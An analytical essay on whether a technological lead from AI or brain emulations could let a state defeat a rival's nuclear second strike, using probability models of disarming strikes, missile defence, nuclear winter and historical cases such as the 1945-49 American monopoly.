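A rival may respond to a threat that does not exist. In a 2018 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends as much on what governments believe it can do as on what it can actually do. A government that thinks an enemy can now find its launchers will act on that belief even if the enemy's tracking software works badly.

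For example, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact ahead. Even so, according to another article from the Naval Submarine League, Sputnik and the supposed gap were among the reasons why the United States sped up production of its first long-range missiles, including those for submarines.

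Pimpale offers a weaker example. He says the Soviet Union greatly expanded its warhead stockpile in the 1980s in response to American missile defence research. But the stockpile had already been growing for about three decades when President Reagan announced that research programme in 1983, so it is hard to tell how much of the later growth was a response.

Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that Russian commentators dismissed the 2006 article's calculation as illogical and badly done, but also speculated about why anyone had published it. They could reject the numbers and still read the article as a sign of American intentions. Ross also expects other governments to react if they accept Long and Green's account of American tracking. Some might give up competing, but the major powers would feel compelled to build more weapons, and in a crisis both sides would have more reason to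 fire first.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, centres his argument on confidence in the second strike. He thinks that the less confident a nuclear state is that its forces would survive an attack, the more willing it will be to put unreliable automation into its nuclear systems. He suggests that this may explain Russia's interest in uncrewed, nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, and that North Korea and Pakistan might also be tempted. He adds that a faster conventional war could push governments towards launching on warning and delegating launch authority in advance, because they might fear losing before they had time to decide.

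Horowitz also takes the opposite case seriously. Armed forces want reliable weapons, and leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear ones. The US Air Force decided against flying its new B-21 bomber without a crew, and in 2022 the United States promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Better software might also detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. Horowitz admits there is too little evidence to decide between the two views. His claim about confidence is still plausible, and the part about launch on warning would apply to emulations as much as to AI. A government that fears for its missiles has the same reason to fire early whether AI or emulations designed the weapons aimed at them.

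He also writes that people typically expect too much of a new technology at first, then trust it too little, and judge it accurately only after long experience. In the first period, both a leading state and its rival might overrate the leading state's ability to find submarines. The rival would then take emergency measures against a strike that could not succeed.

The quickest measures are also the most dangerous. New silos cannot start a war by accident, but they take years to build. A government that has the sensors can order launch on warning within a day, and from then on a false alarm might lead to a real launch against the leading state's cities. If, for illustration, the probability of this is one in 1,000 each year, the risk over ten years is about 1 per cent. If fear of a research lead raises the yearly probability to one in 100, the ten-year risk is nearly 10 per cent.

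A leading state with no plan to attack therefore has a reason to reassure its rival. Horowitz suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning, and regular exchanges of information about military systems that use AI, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. These measures might correct an exaggerated fear, but they would do little to reassure a government with good evidence that its submarines were no longer hidden.

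## How sure would a government have to be before striking?

A disarming strike has to succeed at many separate tasks at once, so good odds on each can still mean poor odds overall. Take a rival with eight missile submarines at sea and 100 dispersed mobile launchers. If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and a 98 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and the failures are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is

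$$0.95^8 \times 0.98^{100} \approx 0.66 \times 0.13 \approx 0.09,$$

or about 9 per cent. That leaves out silos, bombers and command posts. The launchers lower the odds more than the submarines do, simply because there are more of them. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 108 targets, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each.

Missile defence improves these odds, but unevenly. The table assumes that each launcher carries one warhead and each submarine 64, the average Russian load.

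| Share of warheads the defence stops | Chance that none arrives from launchers | Chance that none arrives from submarines | Chance that none arrives at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13% | 66% | 9% |
| 50% | 37% | 66% | 24% |
| 90% | 82% | 66% | 54% |
| 99% | 98% | 83% | 81% |
| 99.9% | nearly 100% | 98% | 97% |

A defence that stops nine warheads in ten can counter most of the launchers that escape a first strike, but it hardly changes the outcome if a submarine escapes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expresses doubt that any attacker could be certain enough to rely on a first strike alone, but describes it as plausible that defences could intercept warheads from the launchers it missed. On these figures, that would work against scattered launchers, while stopping a submarine's warheads would require interception rates far above anything yet tested.

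### When one mistake saves the whole fleet

The 9 per cent figure assumes that whether one weapon escapes has no bearing on whether another does. Suppose instead that the eight submarines can escape only if the attacker's model of sonar conditions is wrong, that such an error would save all of them, and that its chance is 5 per cent. Each submarine still has a 95 per cent chance of being found and destroyed, but now either all eight are lost or all eight survive. If the launchers can likewise escape only through a single shared error, with a chance of 2 per cent, the chance of destroying every weapon is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93 per cent.

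An average of two launchers and 0.4 of a submarine survive in both cases. If failures are independent, the attacker usually faces a few launchers and sometimes a submarine, but if there is a shared error in the sonar model, it faces eight submarines carrying 512 warheads. A defence that stops 90 per cent of those warheads lets about 51 through, and one that stops 99 per cent lets about five through. Missile defence is therefore good protection against independent failures but poor protection against an error that affects the whole plan.

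A real attack would fall between the two cases. Better engineering can make separate failures rarer, but it cannot make the attack more likely to succeed than the attacker's main assumptions are to be right.

Emulated researchers could also introduce shared errors. If a sonar engineer tends to misjudge noise under Arctic ice, a thousand copies of that engineer will probably misjudge it too, including the copies that check the work. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects favouritism within "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, to make expert advice less reliable. A government could reduce both problems by having copies of different people check each other's work, if it had emulated enough different specialists.

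### Why nobody can rehearse the whole attack

In 1994 The American Prospect observed that no country had ever fired a nuclear missile at a real target, and none has since. Governments know how these weapons perform from test flights, exercises and calculations.

An attacker could test many parts of a disarming strike. It could fire missiles at test ranges and practice hunting its own submarines. It could also check its tracking of the rival's submarines by predicting when and where each would return to port and comparing the predictions with satellite pictures. Two years of correct predictions would be real evidence that it could track them in peacetime, but armed forces keep some decoys, frequencies and routes in reserve for war.

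A full rehearsal against the rival's real forces would look like the start of an attack, and the rival might fire. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to rely on models of the target, which are only as good as the attacker's knowledge of systems the rival keeps secret. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that neutralising a nuclear arsenal before rivals notice and intervene would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person).

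Emulated researchers could run far more simulations, but that would reduce only the random error in their estimates, not errors in their assumptions. Suppose they simulate the attack on the eight submarines a million times, assuming a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. They will find a 66.3 per cent chance of destroying all eight, accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point. If the chance per submarine is really 80 per cent, because the rival has fitted a decoy they don't know about, the chance of destroying all eight is only 17 per cent. Intelligence about the submarines, such as a stolen maintenance manual, might improve the estimate more than the million runs.

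The researchers could also imagine themselves as the rival's engineers and list everything that might go wrong. This would probably improve the plan, but it might also make the government less confident, because its spies would have more possible countermeasures to rule out.

The rival can interfere with the data as well. Lalwani argues that a government could be certain it had found every weapon only if it were certain it had seen through every countermeasure. She cites Geist's argument that AI could help a state deceive those searching for its weapons as much as it helps them search. Geist also thinks some of these search problems may be too hard for even very advanced AI to compute, a claim Winter-Levy hesitates to endorse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives manipulated inputs and the lack of training data as reasons governments will not hand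 nuclear decisions to AI. Emulated officers would not need training data in the same way, but they would have no more experience of nuclear war than the people they were copied from.

### Other countries with nuclear weapons

An attack on the United States could bring in Britain and France, because NATO's founding treaty commits its members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The essay by pimpale mostly leaves these countries out to save space, and says much the same tactics would work against them.

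That is probably true of the tactics, but each additional navy gives the attacker another chance to be wrong. Suppose one British and one French submarine are at sea, each with the same 5 per cent chance of escape. If all failures are independent, the attacker's chance of complete success falls only from 9 to 8 per cent. In the case with shared errors, it falls from 93 to 84 per cent, because the attacker needs a correct model of each navy's boats. Third states therefore matter most to an attacker that already has good odds against its main rival.

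*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers the smaller nuclear powers much easier to disarm, since they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them. But if the attacker is unwilling to lose any city, the strike fails if even one submarine survives.

A country with no alliance to the victim could also respond. Missiles from American silos would have to fly over Russia to reach China, and Russian officers watching them on radar would have minutes to decide whether Russia was the target. If they waited, Russia would still have its whole arsenal afterwards, while the United States would have used part of its own. The number of countries to consider may also grow. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), introducing a set of essays on emerging technology, call the spread of militarily useful technology to additional powers the "horizontal" side of strategic stability.

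### One city, several or none

The odds also depend on how much damage the attacker will accept. In the example with independent failures and no missile defence, a government that will accept no warheads getting through has a 9 per cent chance of staying within its limit. The chance rises to 27 per cent if it will accept one warhead, 45 per cent if it will accept two, and 65 per cent if it will accept five. Beyond that, accepting more damage hardly improves the odds until the government is willing to lose more than 60 targets, because in the remaining third of cases at least one submarine has escaped.

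A simple formula shows how sure a government would need to be. Let *G* be what it expects to gain if the strike succeeds and *L* what it expects to lose if the strike fails, both compared with not attacking. If it weighs gains and losses by their probability, the strike looks worthwhile only when the chance of success *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If failure would be ten times as bad as success would be good, the government needs to be more than 91 per cent sure of success before striking. If failure would be a hundred times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. This comparison helps explain why leaders disagree, although they do not decide on war with a formula.

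Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academic specialists think a strike is pointless unless it is nearly certain to succeed completely, since even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. The other school, whose approach has long been American policy, seeks to limit damage and sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. He says the level of damage that counts as unacceptable is a political question that nobody can settle in advance.

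Historical evidence suggests that leaders set a very low limit on the losses they would accept, at least in private. Shapley (2013) reports in *Promise and Power*, a biography of Robert McNamara, that during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 McNamara, then secretary of defence, decided that even one Soviet warhead on one American city was unacceptable, even though the United States had far more long-range weapons than the Soviet Union. In public he was closely identified with the strategists who calculated how to fight a nuclear war, so his official doctrine would have been a poor guide to what he would risk.

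A year earlier, the same administration had considered striking first. During the crisis over Berlin, the White House adviser Kaysen (1961) warned that the existing war plan was so large that the Soviet Union would notice it starting and inevitably retaliate, probably against American and European cities. He proposed preparing a smaller first strike, aimed at Soviet long-range forces and planned to kill as few civilians as possible. Later, in *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy, January 5*, he passed on a warning that civilian casualties in a nuclear war would be enormous in any event. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Kennedy knew about the first-strike plan but was more interested in ways to prevent the use of nuclear weapons.

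Secret US government studies of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which the National Security Archive also describes, soon made the idea less attractive. The 1958 study predicted that the United States would come out ahead despite terrible destruction, and the 1962 study still predicted that American forces would remain superior. The 1963 study found that neither side could avoid very severe damage and high casualties, even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

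These cases are some evidence that a government would need to be extremely sure, but in all of them leaders had a tolerable alternative to striking. Kaysen wrote his plan for a situation in which war might be about to start anyway. A government that expects to be attacked compares the damage from retaliation with the damage from waiting. If it would lose ten cities to retaliation and 200 to an enemy first strike, attacking first loses fewer cities on average once the chance of an enemy strike exceeds 5 per cent. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* points out that a mistaken belief in such a danger can have the same effect.

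Governments have also held back for reasons other than fear of retaliation. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says this was partly because its leaders did not want to be seen as the aggressor and thought the public would not tolerate such an attack.

### Fallout and nuclear winter

A successful strike could still harm the attacker. Most fallout from explosions at the silos would land in the rival's country, but winds would carry some across borders. After an American attack on China, the prevailing westerly winds would blow fallout towards South Korea and Japan, both American allies. According to pimpale, very small warheads might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, if they were accurate enough to destroy hardened silos.

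Nuclear winter is the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. If the fires carried enough soot into the stratosphere, where rain couldn't wash it out, the soot would block sunlight for years and harvests would fail. In 2022, climate and food researchers including Alan Robock of Rutgers University estimated that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

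Other scientists dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the fires that would follow a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would get there to cool the climate seriously. Robock and his colleagues rejected that result. The amount depends on how much fuel a modern city contains, how fiercely it would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Researchers can check their models against large forest fires that have carried smoke into the stratosphere, but they have no way to run such a test on a city.

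An attacker's risk from nuclear winter depends mainly on how many cities burn. Silos in open country have little around them to burn, but naval bases and command posts are often in or near cities. A strike that worked perfectly and spared most cities might have only a small effect on the climate. But if several submarines escaped and fired at the attacker's cities, the attacker would suffer the retaliation and then perhaps a famine. Nuclear winter therefore mostly increases *L*, the loss if the strike fails. Because the science is unsettled, a cautious government would have to allow for the worse estimates.

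### Would backups make a society harder to deter?

An emulation can keep copies of itself in distant places, so destroying the computer that runs it need not destroy the person. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford a new archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experience. By the storage figures given earlier, one emulation would fit on 150 to 250 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which could be kept in a single room in a disused mine.

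This is why Shulman thought that a society of emulations willing to accept deletion could bear losing 90 per cent of its members. In the formula, backups reduce *L*. If they made failure a hundredth as bad, a government that had needed to be 99 per cent sure would need to be only 50 per cent sure.

Whether a backup counts as survival depends partly on what people believe about themselves. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. If a country's emulations were divided in the same way, many of them would see a nuclear attack as a threat to their lives, even with backups stored in the mine.

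A stored emulation also can't do anything until a computer runs it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Whole brain emulation* observes that once one emulation exists, making more is easy if the hardware is cheap to build, but it might not be after a nuclear attack. An early emulation on 20,000 H100 chips would need about 14 megawatts for the chips alone, so a thousand such emulations would need as much power as about 14 large nuclear reactors produce. Advanced chips come from a few factories, many of them in Taiwan, and a war with China would probably cut off access to the ones in Taiwan. Shulman assumes that the survivors could rebuild quickly using "the spoils of war", but a rival destroyed by nuclear weapons would have few factories left to take.

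A rival that understood this would aim its surviving warheads at power stations, data centres and chip factories. It might need fewer warheads than it would to deter an ordinary country. The electromagnetic pulse from one warhead exploding high above the atmosphere would kill few people directly, but it could be the worst attack for a society that depended on computers. Shielding the hardware would help, though it would cost money. Spreading the hardware out would also help.

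How far emulations can spread out depends on their speed. Signals take time to travel, and Hanson calculates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable delay. He expects most emulations to crowd into a few dense cities, which would be ideal targets. In *Hanson's Predictions*, the economist Bryan Caplan doubts that they would crowd together, because virtual workers lose most of the social reasons for living near one another. He is probably right about early emulations, since by Hanson's reasoning those running at five times human speed could be 3,000 kilometres apart. But the fastest emulations, which would contribute most to a large research lead, would also be the hardest to disperse.

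Hanson writes that emulations need not fear death but would still fear the destruction of war. He also expects most of them to fear the theft of their minds, since a thief could enslave or torture a stolen copy. A rival that held such copies could threaten to do this, and backups would not protect against it.

The biological population, which would probably include the leaders and their families for decades, would have no backups. Retaliation would kill them directly or starve them through nuclear winter. If those leaders answer to voters, the emulations' backups would have very little effect on their decision whether to strike.

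Backups would matter more if rulers stopped depending on the citizens who had none. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* warns that once machines do the work of an economy, its rulers have less practical reason to defend civilians, which makes risks more attractive to rulers who are themselves safe. Hanson thinks strong central rule would be easier to sustain among emulations, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and fill trusted posts with copies of themselves. Pimpale expects authoritarian governments to be more willing to absorb losses. A ruler who had become an emulation, kept copies in several countries and no longer needed the population might strike at much worse odds than McNamara would have accepted.

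## Does nuclear deterrence limit what any technological lead can win?

A "ceiling" on what a technological lead can win may mean that no lead, however long, could defeat a second strike. More modestly, it may mean that nobody can conquer a state whose second strike survives. Or it may mean that a surviving second strike also protects a state from domination by other means, such as economic pressure, propaganda or proxy wars. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

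Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw a similar distinction from the attacker's side in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state has "subnuclear dominance" if it can subdue its adversaries while their deterrents still work, and a "strategic monopoly" if it has also overturned the nuclear balance. Like almost everyone who writes on the question, they are writing about AI. But most of the arguments concern what new technology could do, so they apply equally to technology invented by emulations.

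### Resolve and wealth

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run the greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but when Russia cares enough about an issue, it can limit how far the United States can push by taking steps that make nuclear escalation or an accident more likely.

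James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the same point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A dispute between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting risk.

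Let *S* be what a dispute is worth to a government and *L* what a nuclear war would cost it. Backing down loses *S*, while standing firm brings a probability *q* of losing *L*. Standing firm is then worthwhile as long as

$$q < \frac{S}{L}.$$

Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units in a war, and a province is worth 5 units to the leading state and 50 to the rival that owns it. The leading state gives up when the risk of war passes 0.5 per cent, while the rival holds out until 5 per cent. A bigger economy does not help the leading state, and may make it more cautious because it has more to lose. But if missile defence cut the leading state's losses to 100 units, it too would hold out until 5 per cent. A research lead could therefore win some disputes by reducing the damage from retaliation, even without defeating the rival's second strike.

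North Korea is the usual example of a poor state resisting rich ones. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea at about a thousand to one, yet neither can make North Korea do much that it doesn't want to do. But North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. For the half-century before that, it relied on China and on artillery within range of Seoul, and nobody invaded it. Its survival shows that wealth does not easily give one state control over another, but nuclear weapons are only part of the reason.

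Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, apply the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They write that if deterrence survives AGI, the first country to build AGI will not rule the world. If the United States lost the race, it could no longer police distant regions but could still defend its own territory.

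Nuclear deterrence might not survive a research lead from brain emulation, but there are reasons to think it would. Nuclear weapons use old technology and are not connected to any network, and governments that saw a threat would protect them better. They could, for example, build a stricter version of Russia's Perimeter system. This "dead hand" would launch automatically unless someone cancelled the launch with a coded message at regular intervals, but a fault in it could start a nuclear war.

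Their most extreme suggestion is that a weaker state could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to explode it there to cause a nuclear winter. This would get round missile defence, but explosions far from any city would produce little of the soot needed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions a more workable version, a "salted" bomb designed to spread as much lasting fallout as possible. Setting one off at home would also kill many of the state's own people, so the threat is hard to believe unless that state is about to be destroyed anyway.

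### Aschenbrenner's case that deterrence would fail

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably let a state destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border to find and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

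Aschenbrenner compares the effect of a lead in superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

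The comparison weakens his case on nuclear forces, because the same coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single Scud launcher. A disarming strike must hit nearly all of its targets, whereas an army can win a tank battle while missing many. He also cites the interception of "99%" of the 300 missiles that Iran fired at Israel in 2024, but most of those were slower drones and cruise missiles, and the ballistic missiles got through more often.

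His figure of thousands of interceptors per missile is more realistic, since it roughly matches the American Physical Society's estimate for interceptors in orbit. It is unclear whether anyone could build that many.

The drones are the most original part of his argument. The range of a small battery-powered aircraft is roughly

$$R = \frac{e f}{g} \times \frac{L}{D} \times \eta,$$

where *e* is the energy in a kilogram of battery, *f* the battery's share of the weight, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *L/D* the ratio of lift to drag and *η* the efficiency of the motor and propeller. With 900,000 joules per kilogram, half the weight in batteries, a lift-to-drag ratio of 5 and an efficiency of 50 per cent, the range is about 115 kilometres. That is too short to cross much of Russia or China, but the obstacle is the battery and not physics. A ruby-throated hummingbird weighs a few grams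 and can fly some 800 kilometres across the Gulf of Mexico without landing.

Even a drone with a hummingbird's range could not open a silo door weighing about 100 tonnes or reach a submarine on patrol. It might damage antennas, puncture a launcher's tyres or kill officers. Aschenbrenner's swarm could therefore plausibly threaten mobile launchers, bombers and command posts, but not the silos and submarines that an attacker most needs to defeat. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical difficulties would slow progress.

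### Inventions nobody has thought of

Aschenbrenner's last argument is that superintelligence might find something entirely new, such as a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "unknown unknowns" and cite a historical example. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Most military planners in 1932 would not have listed the atomic bomb as a future weapon.

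Fearon calls this style of argument "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He replies that if AGI could break into a nuclear command network, the rival could disconnect the network from the outside world. He has no answer to an AGI that could then brainwash the officers, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five worst problems by then. He adds that if every imaginable power were possible, racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

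That is a good reason not to base policy on inventions that nobody can describe, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. The chance of such an invention presumably grows with the length of the lead. To illustrate, suppose each decade of ordinary research had a 2 per cent chance of producing something that could defeat any second strike. A century's worth of research would then have a chance of about 18 per cent. No evidence could establish the true figure. New inventions could also help the rival hide its forces, although the leading state would make most of these inventions.

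### Physics, cost and engineering

Pimpale argues that the requirements of a disarming strike have never been physically impossible, only too expensive. The main obstacles divide as follows.

| Obstacle | Kind of limit | Could a research lead remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater absorbs radar and radio waves | physical | no, but another signal might do instead |
| A missile needs time to reach its target | physical, for a given distance and speed | only with faster weapons or closer bases |
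| Few orbiting interceptors are in range at once | cost | yes, if satellites became cheap enough |
| Underwater drones run out of power | engineering | probably |
| Missiles fail in flight | engineering | largely, after many test flights |
| Nobody can rehearse the whole attack | information | no |

Most of the table supports Pimpale, but no amount of money lets an attacker rehearse against a rival that would shoot back. Fearon adds that no intelligence can predict a truly random choice. If each of 100 launcher crews flips a coin four times to choose among its own 16 tunnels, an attacker must cover all 1,600 tunnels or see where the launchers go. This protects a launcher only until a satellite detects it entering its tunnel, so it depends on gaps in surveillance that a rich attacker might close.

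Physical limits tend to rule out particular methods while leaving others open. A submarine's reactor, for example, emits neutrinos, which no navy can block because they pass through steel, water and rock almost without interacting. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes neutrinos among the signals that a very advanced AI might use, although it wrongly gives missile exhausts as their source. But neutrinos pass through detectors just as easily. A 1,000-tonne detector ten kilometres from a 100-megawatt reactor would register about one a day, and in that time a boat moving at ten kilometres an hour could travel 240 kilometres. Registering one a minute would take a detector of more than a million tonnes. Calling this a limit of physics or of cost is partly a matter of preference.

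Fearon reports a suggestion by his colleague Andrew Lim that if the oceans became transparent, a rival could also move its missile submarines to a lake such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where no enemy boat could follow. If each warhead destroyed any submarine within three kilometres, an attacker who did not know where the boat was would need more than 1,100 warheads to cover Baikal's area of about 31,700 square kilometres. Qinghai is a poor choice because it is only about 30 metres deep.

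None of these obstacles guarantees that a second strike would still be possible against a state with a fifty-year lead. Cost and engineering constrain the leading state less as it gets richer and learns more. It still could not rehearse the attack, but that would restrain only a government that worried the attack might fail.

### Conquest and lost territory

The claim that a surviving second strike prevents conquest has much better support. An invader with intelligent drones might destroy its rival's army in days, but it would then face a government that could still destroy some of the invader's cities and had little left to lose. Fearon argues that this is why a state with a far larger economy or a far better arms industry can no longer take over one that has nuclear weapons.

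Nuclear weapons do not protect all of a country's territory. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, occupied part of Russia's Kursk region and held some of it for months, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that a technological lead might win "marginal territory" even from a nuclear power. A nuclear threat is credible when an invasion endangers the government or the country's core territory, but much less credible when it takes a border district.

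### Proxy wars and small demands

A leading state could also make gains without attacking its rival's territory. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a nuclear war. They expect a state with AGI to win such proxy wars easily and to start more of them. They also doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

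Emulated engineers would be well suited to this kind of competition, because weapons for an ally need only be better than the enemy's, while a disarming strike has to be nearly perfect. The rival's nuclear threat would become credible if the war spread to its own core territory or looked likely to bring down its government. An ally might use its new weapons to go further than the leading state wanted, a risk Goldstein and Salib overlook when they write that the leading state could pick these fights "with impunity".

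*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a slower method, in which the leading state makes a series of demands that are each too small to justify nuclear war. It could also use deniable sabotage against the rival's industry and military research. In the auction example, a demand worth 2 units to the rival justifies only a 0.2 per cent risk of war. Fifty such demands are worth 100 units, which would justify a 10 per cent risk. A rival that judges each demand separately may therefore give up far more than it would have surrendered at once.

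The rival can defend itself by announcing a limit in advance and treating any breach as an attack on everything behind it. The threat is easier to believe when the limit is clear, such as a border or a blockade, than when it is vague, such as "interference". The leading state also takes a risk, because nobody can predict exactly which demand will provoke a nuclear response, which may depend on a leader's domestic troubles or sense of honour. If each demand independently has a 1 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear response, the chance that at least one of fifty does is about 39 per cent.

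The post's main example is an American campaign for Taiwan's independence, backed by overwhelming conventional forces and propaganda to convince the Chinese elite that a war would be hopeless. This is an odd choice for a small demand, because China regards Taiwan as its own territory and a nuclear threat over it would be among China's most believable.

### Growth and persuasion

If a country pulls ahead through economic growth, its rival has no definite act to retaliate against. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could raise growth to tens of per cent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the first is about ten times larger after ten years. A threat to start a nuclear war because another country is getting rich would be hard to believe, unless the rival expected that wealth to pay for a disarming strike.

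*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a state can outgrow a rival until the rival collapses, as the cost of the arms race contributed to the Soviet collapse. That collapse had other causes too, and afterwards Russia kept the arsenal and no foreign power ruled Moscow. The post also predicts that the smaller nuclear powers will become vassals of richer states, and notes that China already has influence over North Korea because it controls much of the country's coal and food imports. But North Korea continued its nuclear tests despite Chinese objections. A rival's growth could lead a nuclear power to lose its allies, its markets and perhaps its political system, but these examples do not show a richer state taking control.

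Winter-Levy is equally doubtful about sanctions, information campaigns and cyber attacks, and calls their record against nuclear-armed states extremely mixed. He adds that governments know what nuclear war looks like but not what losing an AI race would mean. This uncertainty should make a declining rival slower to use nuclear threats, so its deterrent may protect it less against gradual losses than against an invasion.

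Persuasion would avoid the deterrent most completely, because a leader who agrees with the leading state has no wish to threaten it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects very persuasive AI to work well on a leader who has no AI adviser, and much less well on one who does. Emulations are less promising, because an emulated diplomat would be no more charming than the original, though it could spend far longer preparing for each meeting. An emulation of someone who had worked closely with the rival's leader would be more useful, because the leading state could try out demands on it to see which ones caused alarm. Getting a scan of such a person would be hard, and the emulation might still misjudge the leader's reaction.

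### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, no country could retaliate in kind against an American nuclear attack. The monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet policy. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and helped communist governments take power across eastern Europe. In June 1948 it closed the roads and railways to West Berlin, and the United States responded by supplying the city from the air.

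The case is an imperfect test of what a lead could win without deterrence. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and few aircraft that could deliver them, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. American leaders also had moral and political reasons for restraint, and they rarely tied explicit demands to the bomb, so nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have conceded. A state that could destroy its rival's nuclear forces and army while suffering little damage itself would have far more leverage than the United States had then. Goldstein and Salib think it could demand tribute or annex territory, and Pimpale thinks it could change the balance of power without firing a weapon.

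Controlling a country's politics is harder than winning a war against it. Winter-Levy points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had overwhelming technological superiority and still lost. The Allies did impose new governments on Germany and Japan, but only after total defeat and with large occupying forces. A common American planning figure is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, which would mean about 2.9 million for Russia and 28 million for China. Emulated officials could do much of the surveillance and administration, but the occupier would still need people or robots on the streets.

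The US nuclear monopoly ended earlier than many Americans expected. Aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, but according to the Modern War Institute, some senior officials still did not want to believe the evidence. The institute expects no such clear signal when a state builds superintelligence, and emulated researchers working inside an ordinary data centre would not produce one either. A government might therefore attack because it wrongly believed it was still ahead.

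A temporary monopoly also creates pressure to act before it ends. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a similar motive to strike early. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one country a monopoly of power, beginning with spying and cyber attacks and, if those fail, perhaps bombing data centres. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that a government might gamble that a limited attack would stay limited. Emulations would offer the same targets, but their stored scans would be easy to move, so a rival would have to attack before the leading state copied them to sites the rival could not find.
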